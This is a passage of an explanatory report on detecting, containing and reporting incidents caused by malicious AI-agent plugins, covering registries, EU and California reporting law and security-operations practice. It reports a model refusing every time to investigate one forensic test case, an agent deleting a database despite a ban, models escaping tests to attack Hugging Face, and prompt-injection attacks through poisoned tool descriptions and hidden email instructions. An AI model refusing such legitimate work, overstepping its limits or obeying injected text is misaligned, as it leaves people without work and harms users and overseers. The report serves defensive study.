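| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

The code agent's perfect repair score excludes most of its incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated 18 of the 25 risk categories, including deleted files and files posted online, as impossible to repair. These categories made up 78% of the incidents, and for them the system could only try to prevent a repeat.

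On average, the agent took 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to respond. The checks also made safe household and browser tasks take 40% to 44% longer. The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but with so few tests the true rate could be as high as 3.5%. A false alarm matters more here than in ordinary monitoring, because the agent responds by changing things and abandoning its task without asking anyone.

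The success rates probably overstate how well the system would handle an unfamiliar attack, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules by hand using descriptions of the same risks that appeared in the tests. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the detection rate fell to 85% for the code agent, 89% for the browser agent and 96% for the household agent. Some of GPT-5's rules also required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file.

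None of the test categories included a malicious plugin. In the email example, the agent would see only confirmation that the email had gone to the intended person, so it would have no sign of the theft. Requiring the agent to check the email service's log after each message might reveal the hidden recipient. The first email would already have gone, but the theft could end within a minute instead of three days.

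The agent also acts as its own judge. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest that the agent pass uncertain cases to a person. But if a plugin has already misled the agent with injected text, the agent may be confidently wrong. A separate program with the power to disconnect the plugin would be safer.

### Measuring the time to contain

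Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, defines time to contain as the time between the start of an incident and its containment:

time to contain = time of containment − time of start

In the example, the harm began at 09:00 on Monday and the stranger stopped receiving emails at 09:10 on Thursday, so the time to contain was 72 hours and 10 minutes, even though the company took only ten minutes to react. Halving its reaction time would have kept about five more emails from the stranger, compared with about 480 if the company had noticed the theft a day earlier.

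The result also depends on what counts as containment. If the plugin had also stolen a password, the harm could have continued until the company revoked the password at 09:45. To compare incidents, a company has to use the same definition each time.

Real incidents are too rare to measure this well, so Dehghantanha recommends drills. The organisation creates a safe but detectable incident, such as an agent stuck in an endless loop, and times how long an automatic shut-off takes to stop it. A drill for the email example could use a harmless test plugin that copies invented emails to a mailbox the organisation owns. The organisation would measure the time between the first copy and the last.

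Dehghantanha advises reporting the slowest cases as well as the median. Suppose ten drills take 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 40 and 190 minutes. The median of 9.5 minutes would not show that one drill took more than three hours, perhaps because the only person who could block an email address was on holiday.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and hands-on drills that measure response times. A discussion might reveal that nobody knows who controls the email account, but not how long the block takes. Hands-on drills, if held quarterly, would give a company only four measurements a year, too few to learn much about the slowest cases.

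Time alone is also an incomplete measure. A team could finish fastest by wiping all 12 computers at 09:05, but that would destroy most of the evidence on them. A useful drill would also test whether the team can list every copied email and explain how the plugin got in.

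## Who must be told, and who can stop a plugin everywhere?

Usually nobody can switch off every installed copy of a malicious plugin. Registries can stop new installs, and the maker of a host application can block a plugin only in its own product. Reporting laws also leave gaps. If a plugin secretly copies a company's emails, data-protection law often requires the company to report the leak. But if the attacker is the plugin's publisher, no law clearly requires anyone to warn the plugin's other users.

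### Why removal leaves installed copies running

Installing an MCP server from npm usually puts a copy of its code on the user's computer, and deleting the original from the registry doesn't affect that copy. npm also can't easily warn people who have a copy, because anyone can download a package without an account.

The official MCP registry has even less control, because it stores descriptions of servers and not their code. According to Model Context Protocol, the registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and completely broken servers, but users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Its maintainers remove malicious entries by hand, and a removed server typically gets the status "deleted". Model Context Protocol recommends that other catalogues keep this status up to date, but lets them decide whether to drop the server. A removed server may therefore still appear in another catalogue,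 remain available on npm and keep running on users' computers.

A remote MCP server runs on its publisher's infrastructure, so its hosting company can stop it for every user at once. But the attacker may be able to move the server to another hosting company and restart it at the same web address.

Sometimes the service a plugin relies on can stop the harm more precisely. For example, Postmark could in principle have refused to deliver any email to the postmark-mcp attacker's domain, wherever the plugin was installed, and searched its logs for affected customers.

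### What registries, app makers and extension stores can do

| Platform | Can it stop new installs? | Can it disable installed copies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | Only through its own listing | No | None widely reported |
| npm | Yes | No | Removal of more than 500 infected packages in September 2025 |
| ClawHub | Yes | No | A rule from February 2026 that hides a skill after more than three users report it |
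| App directories in ChatGPT and Claude | Yes | Yes, if the calls go through the maker's servers | OpenAI's shutdown of all ChatGPT plugins in 2024 |
| Chrome Web Store | Yes | Yes | The Great Suspender, 2021 |
| Marketplace for the code editor VS Code | Yes | Yes | Two Material Theme extensions, 2025 |

Some registries have milder options. npm can show a warning when someone installs a package or runs `npm audit`, but a user who does neither won't see it. PyPI can quarantine a package, which blocks new installs while staff investigate and lets them restore it if the report was wrong.

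Browser makers can go further because the same company runs the store and the browser. Chrome regularly downloads a list of blocked extensions from Google and disables any that the user has installed. In February 2021 Google did this to The Great Suspender, an extension with about two million users that put unused tabs to sleep. Its original developer had sold it, and the new owner had added suspicious code.

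MCP has no equivalent shared list. The same server can run in several host applications, and each user can give it a different name or install it from a different place. A central block would need a reliable identifier for the plugin, such as a fingerprint of its files, and every host application would have to check that identifier.

Blocking is easier when the host runs in the cloud. ChatGPT sends its calls to remote plugins from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can refuse to send them. A host's maker can switch off plugins for all its users, as OpenAI did when it ended the original ChatGPT plugins in 2024, though for product reasons rather than security ones. However, the publisher's server would still work in other companies' applications.

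### The case against remote disabling

When a company can disable software remotely, one mistake can interrupt millions of people's work. In February 2025, Microsoft removed two Material Theme extensions, which change the appearance of VS Code and had almost nine million installs between them. VS Code then uninstalled them from users' computers. Microsoft had mistaken old, hard-to-read code for malware. It apologised and restored the extensions in March.

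Even a justified block can be disruptive. When Google disabled The Great Suspender, users lost their sleeping tabs and had to recover the addresses by hand. The disruption could be worse if an agent lost a plugin halfway through a task, for example after paying for a flight but before saving the booking reference.

Central control can also disable plugins by accident. In May 2019 a Mozilla certificate expired, and nearly every Firefox add-on stopped working, including one that protects users of the privacy-focused Tor Browser.

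Governments may also pressure whoever can stop a plugin everywhere. In June 2024, Mozilla briefly made several anti-censorship add-ons unavailable in Russia after the Russian regulator demanded it. Rivals can also abuse automatic rules. Under ClawHub's rule, four fake accounts might be enough to hide a legitimate skill.

These are good reasons to limit remote disabling, but not to give it up. Microsoft could restore the themes within weeks, but nobody can recall a stolen email. A reasonable system would block a specific version, tell users why, and let an administrator override the block. Firefox already has a milder block that disables an add-on but lets the user turn it back on.

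### Which reporting duties are in force

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some providers | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No practical effect yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force |
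| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and devices | EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national response team | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
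| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how the personal data is used | National data-protection authority, and sometimes the people affected | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | In force since 2018 |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 changes postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, mostly to December 2027, but did not postpone Article 73, which covers incident reporting. Article 73 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it appears to bind nobody until the definition takes effect. Pinsent Masons, however, counts incident reporting among the delayed rules.

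Article 55 sets no fixed reporting deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and most other harms within 15. They then update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Testing the duties on a malicious email plugin

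The company in the earlier example learned at 09:00 on a Thursday that a plugin had sent about 1,440 of its emails to a stranger.

#### Personal-data breaches

The GDPR fits best because emails usually contain names, addresses and other personal data. The company decides how to use that data, so it must normally report the leak to its national authority within 72 hours of discovering it, which means by 09:00 on Sunday. If it is still working out what leaked, it can send an incomplete report and add details later. If the leak creates a high risk for the people named in the emails, for example because it exposed medical details, the company must tell them too.

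The duty covers only this company's data. Another company with the same plugin must report its own breach, but only after learning of it. If the stolen emails contained business secrets but no personal data, the GDPR wouldn't apply, although a contract or a law for a particular industry might.

#### Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents

The Cyber Resilience Act works well when an attacker hijacks an honest publisher's plugin. TechTarget notes that severe incidents include introducing or running malicious code in a product. A publisher who sells the plugin in the EU would have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack and inform affected users. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a final report is due within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix for an exploited vulnerability.

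The Act works badly for a plugin like postmark-mcp, because the publisher was the attacker and was unlikely to report himself. He also gave the plugin away, and the Act generally doesn't cover free software supplied outside a commercial activity. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes a narrower duty for open-source stewards, which are organisations that support the development of free software. They must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to a registry that only lists it.

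The maker of the host application must report if attackers exploit a flaw in its own product, as an attack through Plugin4Shell would. But postmark-mcp exploited no such flaw. Users chose to install it, and the host ran it as intended.

#### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act defines four kinds of harm as serious: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Email theft might fall under the third, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

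However, the AI system must have led to the harm at least indirectly. In this case, the agent sent the email its user wanted, and the plugin's ordinary code added the stranger to it. A lawyer could argue that the agent contributed by calling the plugin, but the link is weak. An office email assistant would also rarely count as high-risk, a category that mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The model's developer has a separate duty under Article 55, but its records would probably contain no sign of the theft.

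The case for reporting is stronger when a tool description has been poisoned. If the description leads a model to collect thousands of customer records and send them away, the model's own output helps cause the harm.

#### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four triggers, including loss of control that causes injury, a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards, and a catastrophic risk that becomes real. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that the definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A plugin that adds a hidden recipient by itself closely fits that exclusion.

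The researcher who discovers a harmful plugin and the registry that removes it are often the first to know about it, but no law clearly requires them to tell anyone.

### The European Commission's inquiries

The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real systems during tests are the first major test of reporting under the AI Act. In these incidents, as in plugin cases, a developer can't report what it doesn't know its agents have done.

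The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests covered how developers secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

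On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents and their effects in the EU. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

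KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

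#### Does the Act cover tests?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. A Commission official takes a different view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

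The Act's text offers some support to both sides. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", which seems to help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit this well. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so it may cover some of the models involved and not others. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research. MLex (2026) reports that some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the EU should change the law.

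### What others need from an incident report

A company can meet every legal deadline without giving others enough information to prevent the same harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's code of practice calls for much more, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. But neither list specifically includes a plugin's name and version.

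Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a fuller report based on methods from fields such as aviation. They group causes into three types:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, such as a missing filter for injected text.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task, the tools and the information available, such as a poisoned tool description.
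- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

Microsoft's invoice example involves all three. The host passed on a changed tool description without checking it, the description contained a malicious instruction, and the agent followed that instruction as if it came from the user. If a report mentioned only the bad description, the company might replace the plugin without adding the missing check.

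Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in the report from what the developer or the deploying organisation should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Subject | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant logs with sensitive text removed | Full inputs, outputs and written reasoning |
| AI system | Exact version, public documentation and harmless settings | Records of changes, training and safeguards |
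| Plugin | Name, version, possible actions, services it can reach, instructions, login requirements and data it collects | Its actual calls and responses, the source of its access, its state before and after, and errors |

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, but the public accounts don't show whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway. Without the logs and details of the fix, outsiders can't judge how much risk remains.

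The proposal is less suited to cases like postmark-mcp, where the agent behaved normally. The most useful evidence there was one line of the plugin's code and the attacker's email domain. A report on a malicious plugin should therefore also include indicators of compromise, such as fingerprints of its files and the addresses it contacted. Ezell and colleagues used only public information when they applied their framework to EchoLeak, so there is no evidence yet that such reports lead to better fixes.

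Full reports may also reveal private data from logs, and companies may fear that the details will expose them to lawsuits. Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure system exists for sharing such material between organisations, and that regulators who receive it may lack the expertise to analyse it.

### Where people share warnings now

Security companies' blog posts have carried most of the useful warnings about malicious plugins. Koi's post about postmark-mcp, for example, gave the attacker's domain.

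The OSV database suits automatic checks better. Its entry for postmark-mcp identifies the package in machine-readable form, so a company can compare its inventory with the database without waiting for someone to read a blog. This works well for npm packages but less well for a skill someone has copied into a project folder under a new name.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw mainly on news reports. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), for instance, summarises the attack and classifies the harm in a short AI-generated text. Such entries help researchers study trends, but they rarely contain the technical details a company needs to check its own systems. Researchers also need to analyse the incidents they collect, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes that analysis as still at an early stage.

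Official channels share little with the public so far. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to authorities through a single EU platform. According to McGuireWoods (2025), California must let the public report critical safety incidents, but it will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. These summaries would come too late to stop a harmful plugin and wouldn't name it.

Host applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor could check each plugin against existing warnings in the OSV database before starting it. A new entry could then stop copies already installed on thousands of computers. Each organisation could choose which lists to trust and override mistaken entries, so no single company would control which plugins were blocked. The check would still miss a malicious plugin that nobody had reported, or a remote server that changed its code without changing its name.

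## How does this compare with security operations for ordinary software?

Most of a conventional security team's work carries over to plugins, including central logging, triage, isolating computers and revoking access. The work changes most when text has misled a model, because a single test can't reliably reproduce the failure or confirm a fix. The figures for ordinary intrusions are much better than those for harmful plugins, but the two sets measure different things.

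### A conventional security team at work

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team that monitors their systems and responds to attacks. Sensors on laptops and servers record programs, files and logins, and network sensors record connections. A central log system collects these records, compares them with rules and raises alerts. Analysts then triage the alerts, deciding which are real and which need attention first.

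In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a nine-person team at a US supercomputing centre with more than 17,000 active users. At 03:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker connected to a misconfigured database there, and two minutes later downloaded three files to the database's server. The server then began scanning other computers and guessing passwords. The attack set off about 1,100 network alerts, nearly all of them about what the server did after the break-in. Analysts cut off the server and suspended related servers, but they were still doing forensic work on 23 December.

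In April 2025, the US standards agency NIST revised its guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide divides the work into six functions, which also fit the earlier example of the malicious email plugin.

| Function | General task | In the email-plugin example |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and assign authority | Decide who may disable a plugin across the company |
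| Identify | Know the organisation's systems and risks | Keep an inventory of agents and plugins |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Approve exact plugin versions |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Compare the email service's log with the agents' calls |
| Respond | Contain, investigate and report | Disconnect the 12 computers and trace the copied emails |
| Recover | Restore normal work | Rebuild computers and restart the agents safely |

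The previous guide, from 2012, described a cycle that ended with a review after each incident. Nelson and colleagues explain that incidents were fairly rare then and usually ended within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they recommend sharing lessons as soon as someone learns them. They also left out detailed instructions because techniques change too quickly, so a company has to write its own steps for responding to a harmful plugin.

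The Coalition for Secure AI has matched each of the six functions to AI systems, but many of its suggestions are for organisations that train models. For example, it suggests recovering by retraining the model from a trusted version. That doesn't help a company whose email plugin turned malicious, because the model was never damaged.

### Conventional figures for scale

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, an outside party told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in 14%, often by demanding a ransom.

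Some intruders go unnoticed for much longer, with a median of 122 days for espionage and an average of 393 days for intruders using one particular backdoor. Mandiant therefore considers the common 90-day retention period for logs too short, and a 30-day limit on stored agent conversations would be even shorter.

Figures for conventional security operations also vary by source. At the supercomputing centre, the team detected 66% of successful attacks on the same day, but investigations then took 53 days on average. Mandiant sees the cases that organisations bring to a specialist, which probably include fewer simple ones.

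#### False alerts

Yang and colleagues examined 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, which are correct detections of something the organisation considers acceptable. For example, a scanner might report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it.

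For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21 practitioners. The interviewees attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. A changed tool description will often be a benign trigger too. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove such alerts, because the description really did change, but a list of expected updates could.

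The 0.01% is hard to compare with the 0.13% precision estimated earlier for a detector of attacked agent sessions. That estimate assumed an attack rate and counted sessions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted alerts, and a single attack can cause a thousand alerts. Their data also came from one centre with an unusually open network. Even with so many alerts, network monitoring missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

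Combining alerts can help a great deal. Roelofs (2024) tested a model that does this at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it found all 592 attacks with two false positives. With so many attacks, the study probably defined an attack more broadly than the count of 11 at the supercomputing centre did. No organisation has published a comparable set of real plugin attacks on which to repeat the test.

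#### Why the plugin cases aren't comparable

Mandiant measures the time from when an attacker enters one victim's systems to when that victim finds out. The eight days for postmark-mcp run from the release of the harmful version to Koi's public warning. Someone who installed it on the last day was exposed for only a day before the warning, and anyone who never heard the warning may still have it installed.

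There are also too few cases to show that plugin victims notice attacks first less often than Mandiant's clients do. Of the best-known plugin cases, only three involved a real attacker and probable victims: postmark-mcp, the ClawHub skills and the skills.sh clones. Security companies announced all three. If someone other than the victim noticed first 48% of the time, as with Mandiant's clients, three such cases in a row would still happen about 11% of the time (0.48³). The three also aren't a random sample of plugin attacks.

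### Two views of AI incident response

Microsoft argues that most of the fundamentals of incident response still apply, such as putting one person in charge and containing harm early. It adds that staff should feel safe raising an alarm that may turn out to be false. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *When the Playbook Breaks*. They argue that traditional response assumes predictable behaviour, patchable flaws and evidence in familiar places, and that AI systems break these assumptions. They work for the consultancy Deloitte in Italy, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published their article.

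The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Microsoft also says that AI systems behave unpredictably and need new kinds of records, and Meghnagi and colleagues advise extending an existing response programme over 90 days instead of starting again. The view that better fits a plugin incident depends on the cause. Conventional methods work well on malicious code but need more changes when the harm comes from a poisoned tool description or other injected text.

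| Point | Carries over | Needs adapting | No close counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and attribution | Separate accounts and limited permissions | Records that link the user, agent and plugin | An actor that can't reliably explain its own actions |
| Reproducing a failure | Saving evidence and rerunning code | Repeating a task many times | An instruction that the same model obeys only sometimes |
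| What counts as malicious | Lists of known harmful files and addresses | Written limits on what agents may do | Checking every action against the meaning of a request |
| Normal behaviour | Alerts about unusual activity | A baseline for each agent and task | A model update that changes many agents' habits at once |
| Speed | Automatic blocking | Cutting off one plugin while the agent keeps working | None |
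| Patching | Fixing or removing faulty code | Retesting ordinary tasks after a fix | A weakness to injected text that no patch fully removes |
| Types of harm | Theft, damage and interruption | Severity scores for unwanted actions | Little that is specific to plugins |

#### Identity and attribution

In ordinary systems, logs usually connect an action to an account and a computer. This also works for an agent with its own account, but the account doesn't show who wrote an injected instruction.

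Conventional security teams face a similar problem when a caller tricks an employee into granting access. Such calls gave attackers initial access in 11% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Investigators can ask the employee what the caller said, but an agent's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, so they depend more on the stored text when investigating an agent.

#### Reproducing a failure

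An investigator could confirm the postmark-mcp backdoor by sending one ordinary test email, because the added line of code ran every time. A poisoned tool description may work only some of the time, so Meghnagi and colleagues advise reconstructing events from logs instead of trying to reproduce them.

This differs less from ordinary practice than they suggest. People who investigate attacks on ordinary software often can't repeat the attack either, and Mandiant describes intruders who clear logs and disguise changes to files. Both kinds of investigation depend on evidence that someone saved in time.

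#### What counts as malicious

NIST's guide uses a broad legal definition of an incident, which covers anything that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or an organisation's security policies. The deletion of Replit's database would probably qualify, because the agent ignored a ban on changes. An agent that renews an unwanted subscription might not break any written rule, so a company needs to set limits on such actions in advance.

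Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident more narrowly, as a compromise through AI-specific methods that traditional security systems can't identify. That excludes the Replit case, which had no attacker, and arguably postmark-mcp, whose harmful part was ordinary code, so the older definition works better for plugins.

#### Baselines of normal behaviour

A conventional system might raise an alert when an employee downloads far more data than usual. For agents, Meghnagi and colleagues suggest looking for odd sequences of tool calls, unusually many searches, or a burst of refused requests followed by a successful one. The last pattern closely resembles a run of failed logins followed by a successful one, which is a familiar sign of password guessing.

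But an agent's normal behaviour depends on its task and its model. King and colleagues found that one detector became much less accurate when they changed the agent and model. A company may therefore need a new baseline of normal behaviour after each model update, and an attack that begins during the changeover would be hard to spot.

#### Speed

Ordinary attacks can already move too fast for people to stop, although Microsoft names speed as one of the main changes that AI brings. Criminals who break into a company often pass their access to another group, which may then demand a ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

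Security teams respond by automating some of their defences. The supercomputing centre, for instance, automatically blocks the addresses behind some alerts. For agents, Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke access to a single connector within minutes, without shutting down the whole application. An agent can delete a database faster than that, so an organisation has to restrict such actions beforehand.

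#### Patching

Developers can patch a flaw in a host application, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after AIR reported Plugin4Shell, but no patch makes a model immune to injected instructions. Meghnagi and colleagues list partial remedies, such as stricter prompts, filters, fewer permissions, further training or a newer model. Any of these can change how the agent handles unrelated tasks, so they recommend retesting its ordinary tasks as well as the attack.

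A few successful tests aren't enough to show that a fix works. Suppose an injected instruction worked in 5% of runs before the fix. If the fix did nothing, 20 runs in a row would still be harmless 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). It takes 59 harmless runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Ordinary software can also be exposed when no patch is available. Kutscher estimates that attackers exploited new flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. Security teams for ordinary software therefore have experience limiting damage while they wait for a fix.

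#### Types of harm

Microsoft points out that AI systems can cause harms not fully covered by confidentiality, integrity or availability, such as producing dangerous instructions or content that targets particular groups. It also recommends breaks and support for staff who have to read disturbing material. These concerns apply more to public chatbots than to harmful plugins, which mostly steal data, delete it or spend money.

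The unwanted subscription is an exception, because no information is stolen or damaged. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a severity scale from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, that would cover it. The scale rates five kinds of impact, including reputation and finance, from 1 to 4 and uses the highest rating for the whole incident.

### How prepared organisations are

Few organisations appear to have practised stopping an AI system. The largest survey is *The AI Security Gap* by ISACA, a professional association for people in areas such as IT audit and security. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident.

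ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) also reports that 39% didn't know whether such a process existed. Some respondents may not be responsible for AI systems, so these answers don't prove that their organisations were unprepared. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour, but this figure reflects their own estimates rather than timed drills.

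Estimates of how many organisations monitor their agents vary widely. The consultancy BCG and the research company GLG surveyed 302 chief information security officers in March 2026. About 23% had monitoring and logging for agents in use, and 37% were piloting it, though these percentages may cover only some of the respondents. *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), from the security vendor NeuralTrust, reports that 65% monitor agent activity. Including pilots raises the BCG and GLG figure to 60%, so the surveys may differ mainly in what they count as monitoring. Neither figure measures how many organisations keep the text of tool calls.

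Netskope (2026), which sells security software, reports that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. Some delay is expected because a log can only record an action once it has happened, so it is more useful to know how long the discovery takes.

Reported incident rates also differ. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, found that nearly half of organisations had experienced a security incident related to an agent. NeuralTrust found that one in five had experienced a breach, usually a more serious event. Zenity and NeuralTrust both sell protection for agents.

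Many conventional security teams aren't fully prepared either. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* describes a 2026 survey in which Sygnia, which sells incident-response services, polled 600 senior security decision-makers. Almost all their organisations (99%) had a formal response plan, but 73% of the leaders said they wouldn't be fully ready to carry it out if a major attack came the next day.

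### How well AI agents do the response work

AI agents can also help investigate break-ins. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on disk copies from ten computers that the research team had broken into. Each model ran as an agent that could search the disk and read a security product's alerts and scan results. It had to reconstruct the attack, report weaknesses and write a plan for cleaning up. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered alerts, so the agent had to find the rest itself.

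Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints. Three language models scored each agent's reports for detection (finding and explaining a problem) and planning (proposing a correct and complete fix). Their scores closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
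| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7's top score leaves out one of the ten computers because the model refused every time to investigate it. That case, a malicious npm package that stole credentials and spread itself, was the most like a plugin attack. If the refusal counted as zero, the model's scores would fall to about 71% and 59%, and Opus 4.6 would lead on detection.

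Hugging Face had the same problem when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend arranging access to another model, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment, before an incident.

The agents were weakest at detecting hidden persistence, meaning changes that let an attacker's program survive a restart or a clean-up. On average they scored 58.8% on this, compared with 75.4% for malicious files, programs and network addresses. They still did much better than a conventional scanner, which scored 2.1% on persistence.

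The models' clean-up plans were often incomplete. A typical plan removed the visible malicious program but didn't replace leaked credentials, block the attacker's connection or check that the fix had worked. Planning scores, which rate the overall quality of the investigation and response, averaged 31.8%, and no model fully handled any of the ten computers. After a plugin attack, the same mistakes could leave an agent's settings with a start-up command that reinstalls the malware.

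Written procedures helped agents in tests by Wang and colleagues, who gave some of them a skill based on the routines of an experienced response team. The skill contained no answers to the test cases. With it, Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence rose from 68% to 88%, and its planning score for persistence rose from 49% to 75%. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 percentage points on one computer, possibly because the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the listed steps.

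The test doesn't show what would happen if an agent carried out its own plan. In the keyv attack, for instance, revoking a stolen credential too early could have triggered more damage. The test also used disks from ordinary break-ins, not records of an agent's conversations and tool calls, so it doesn't measure how well a model would trace harm to a poisoned tool description. Models released since then may do better.
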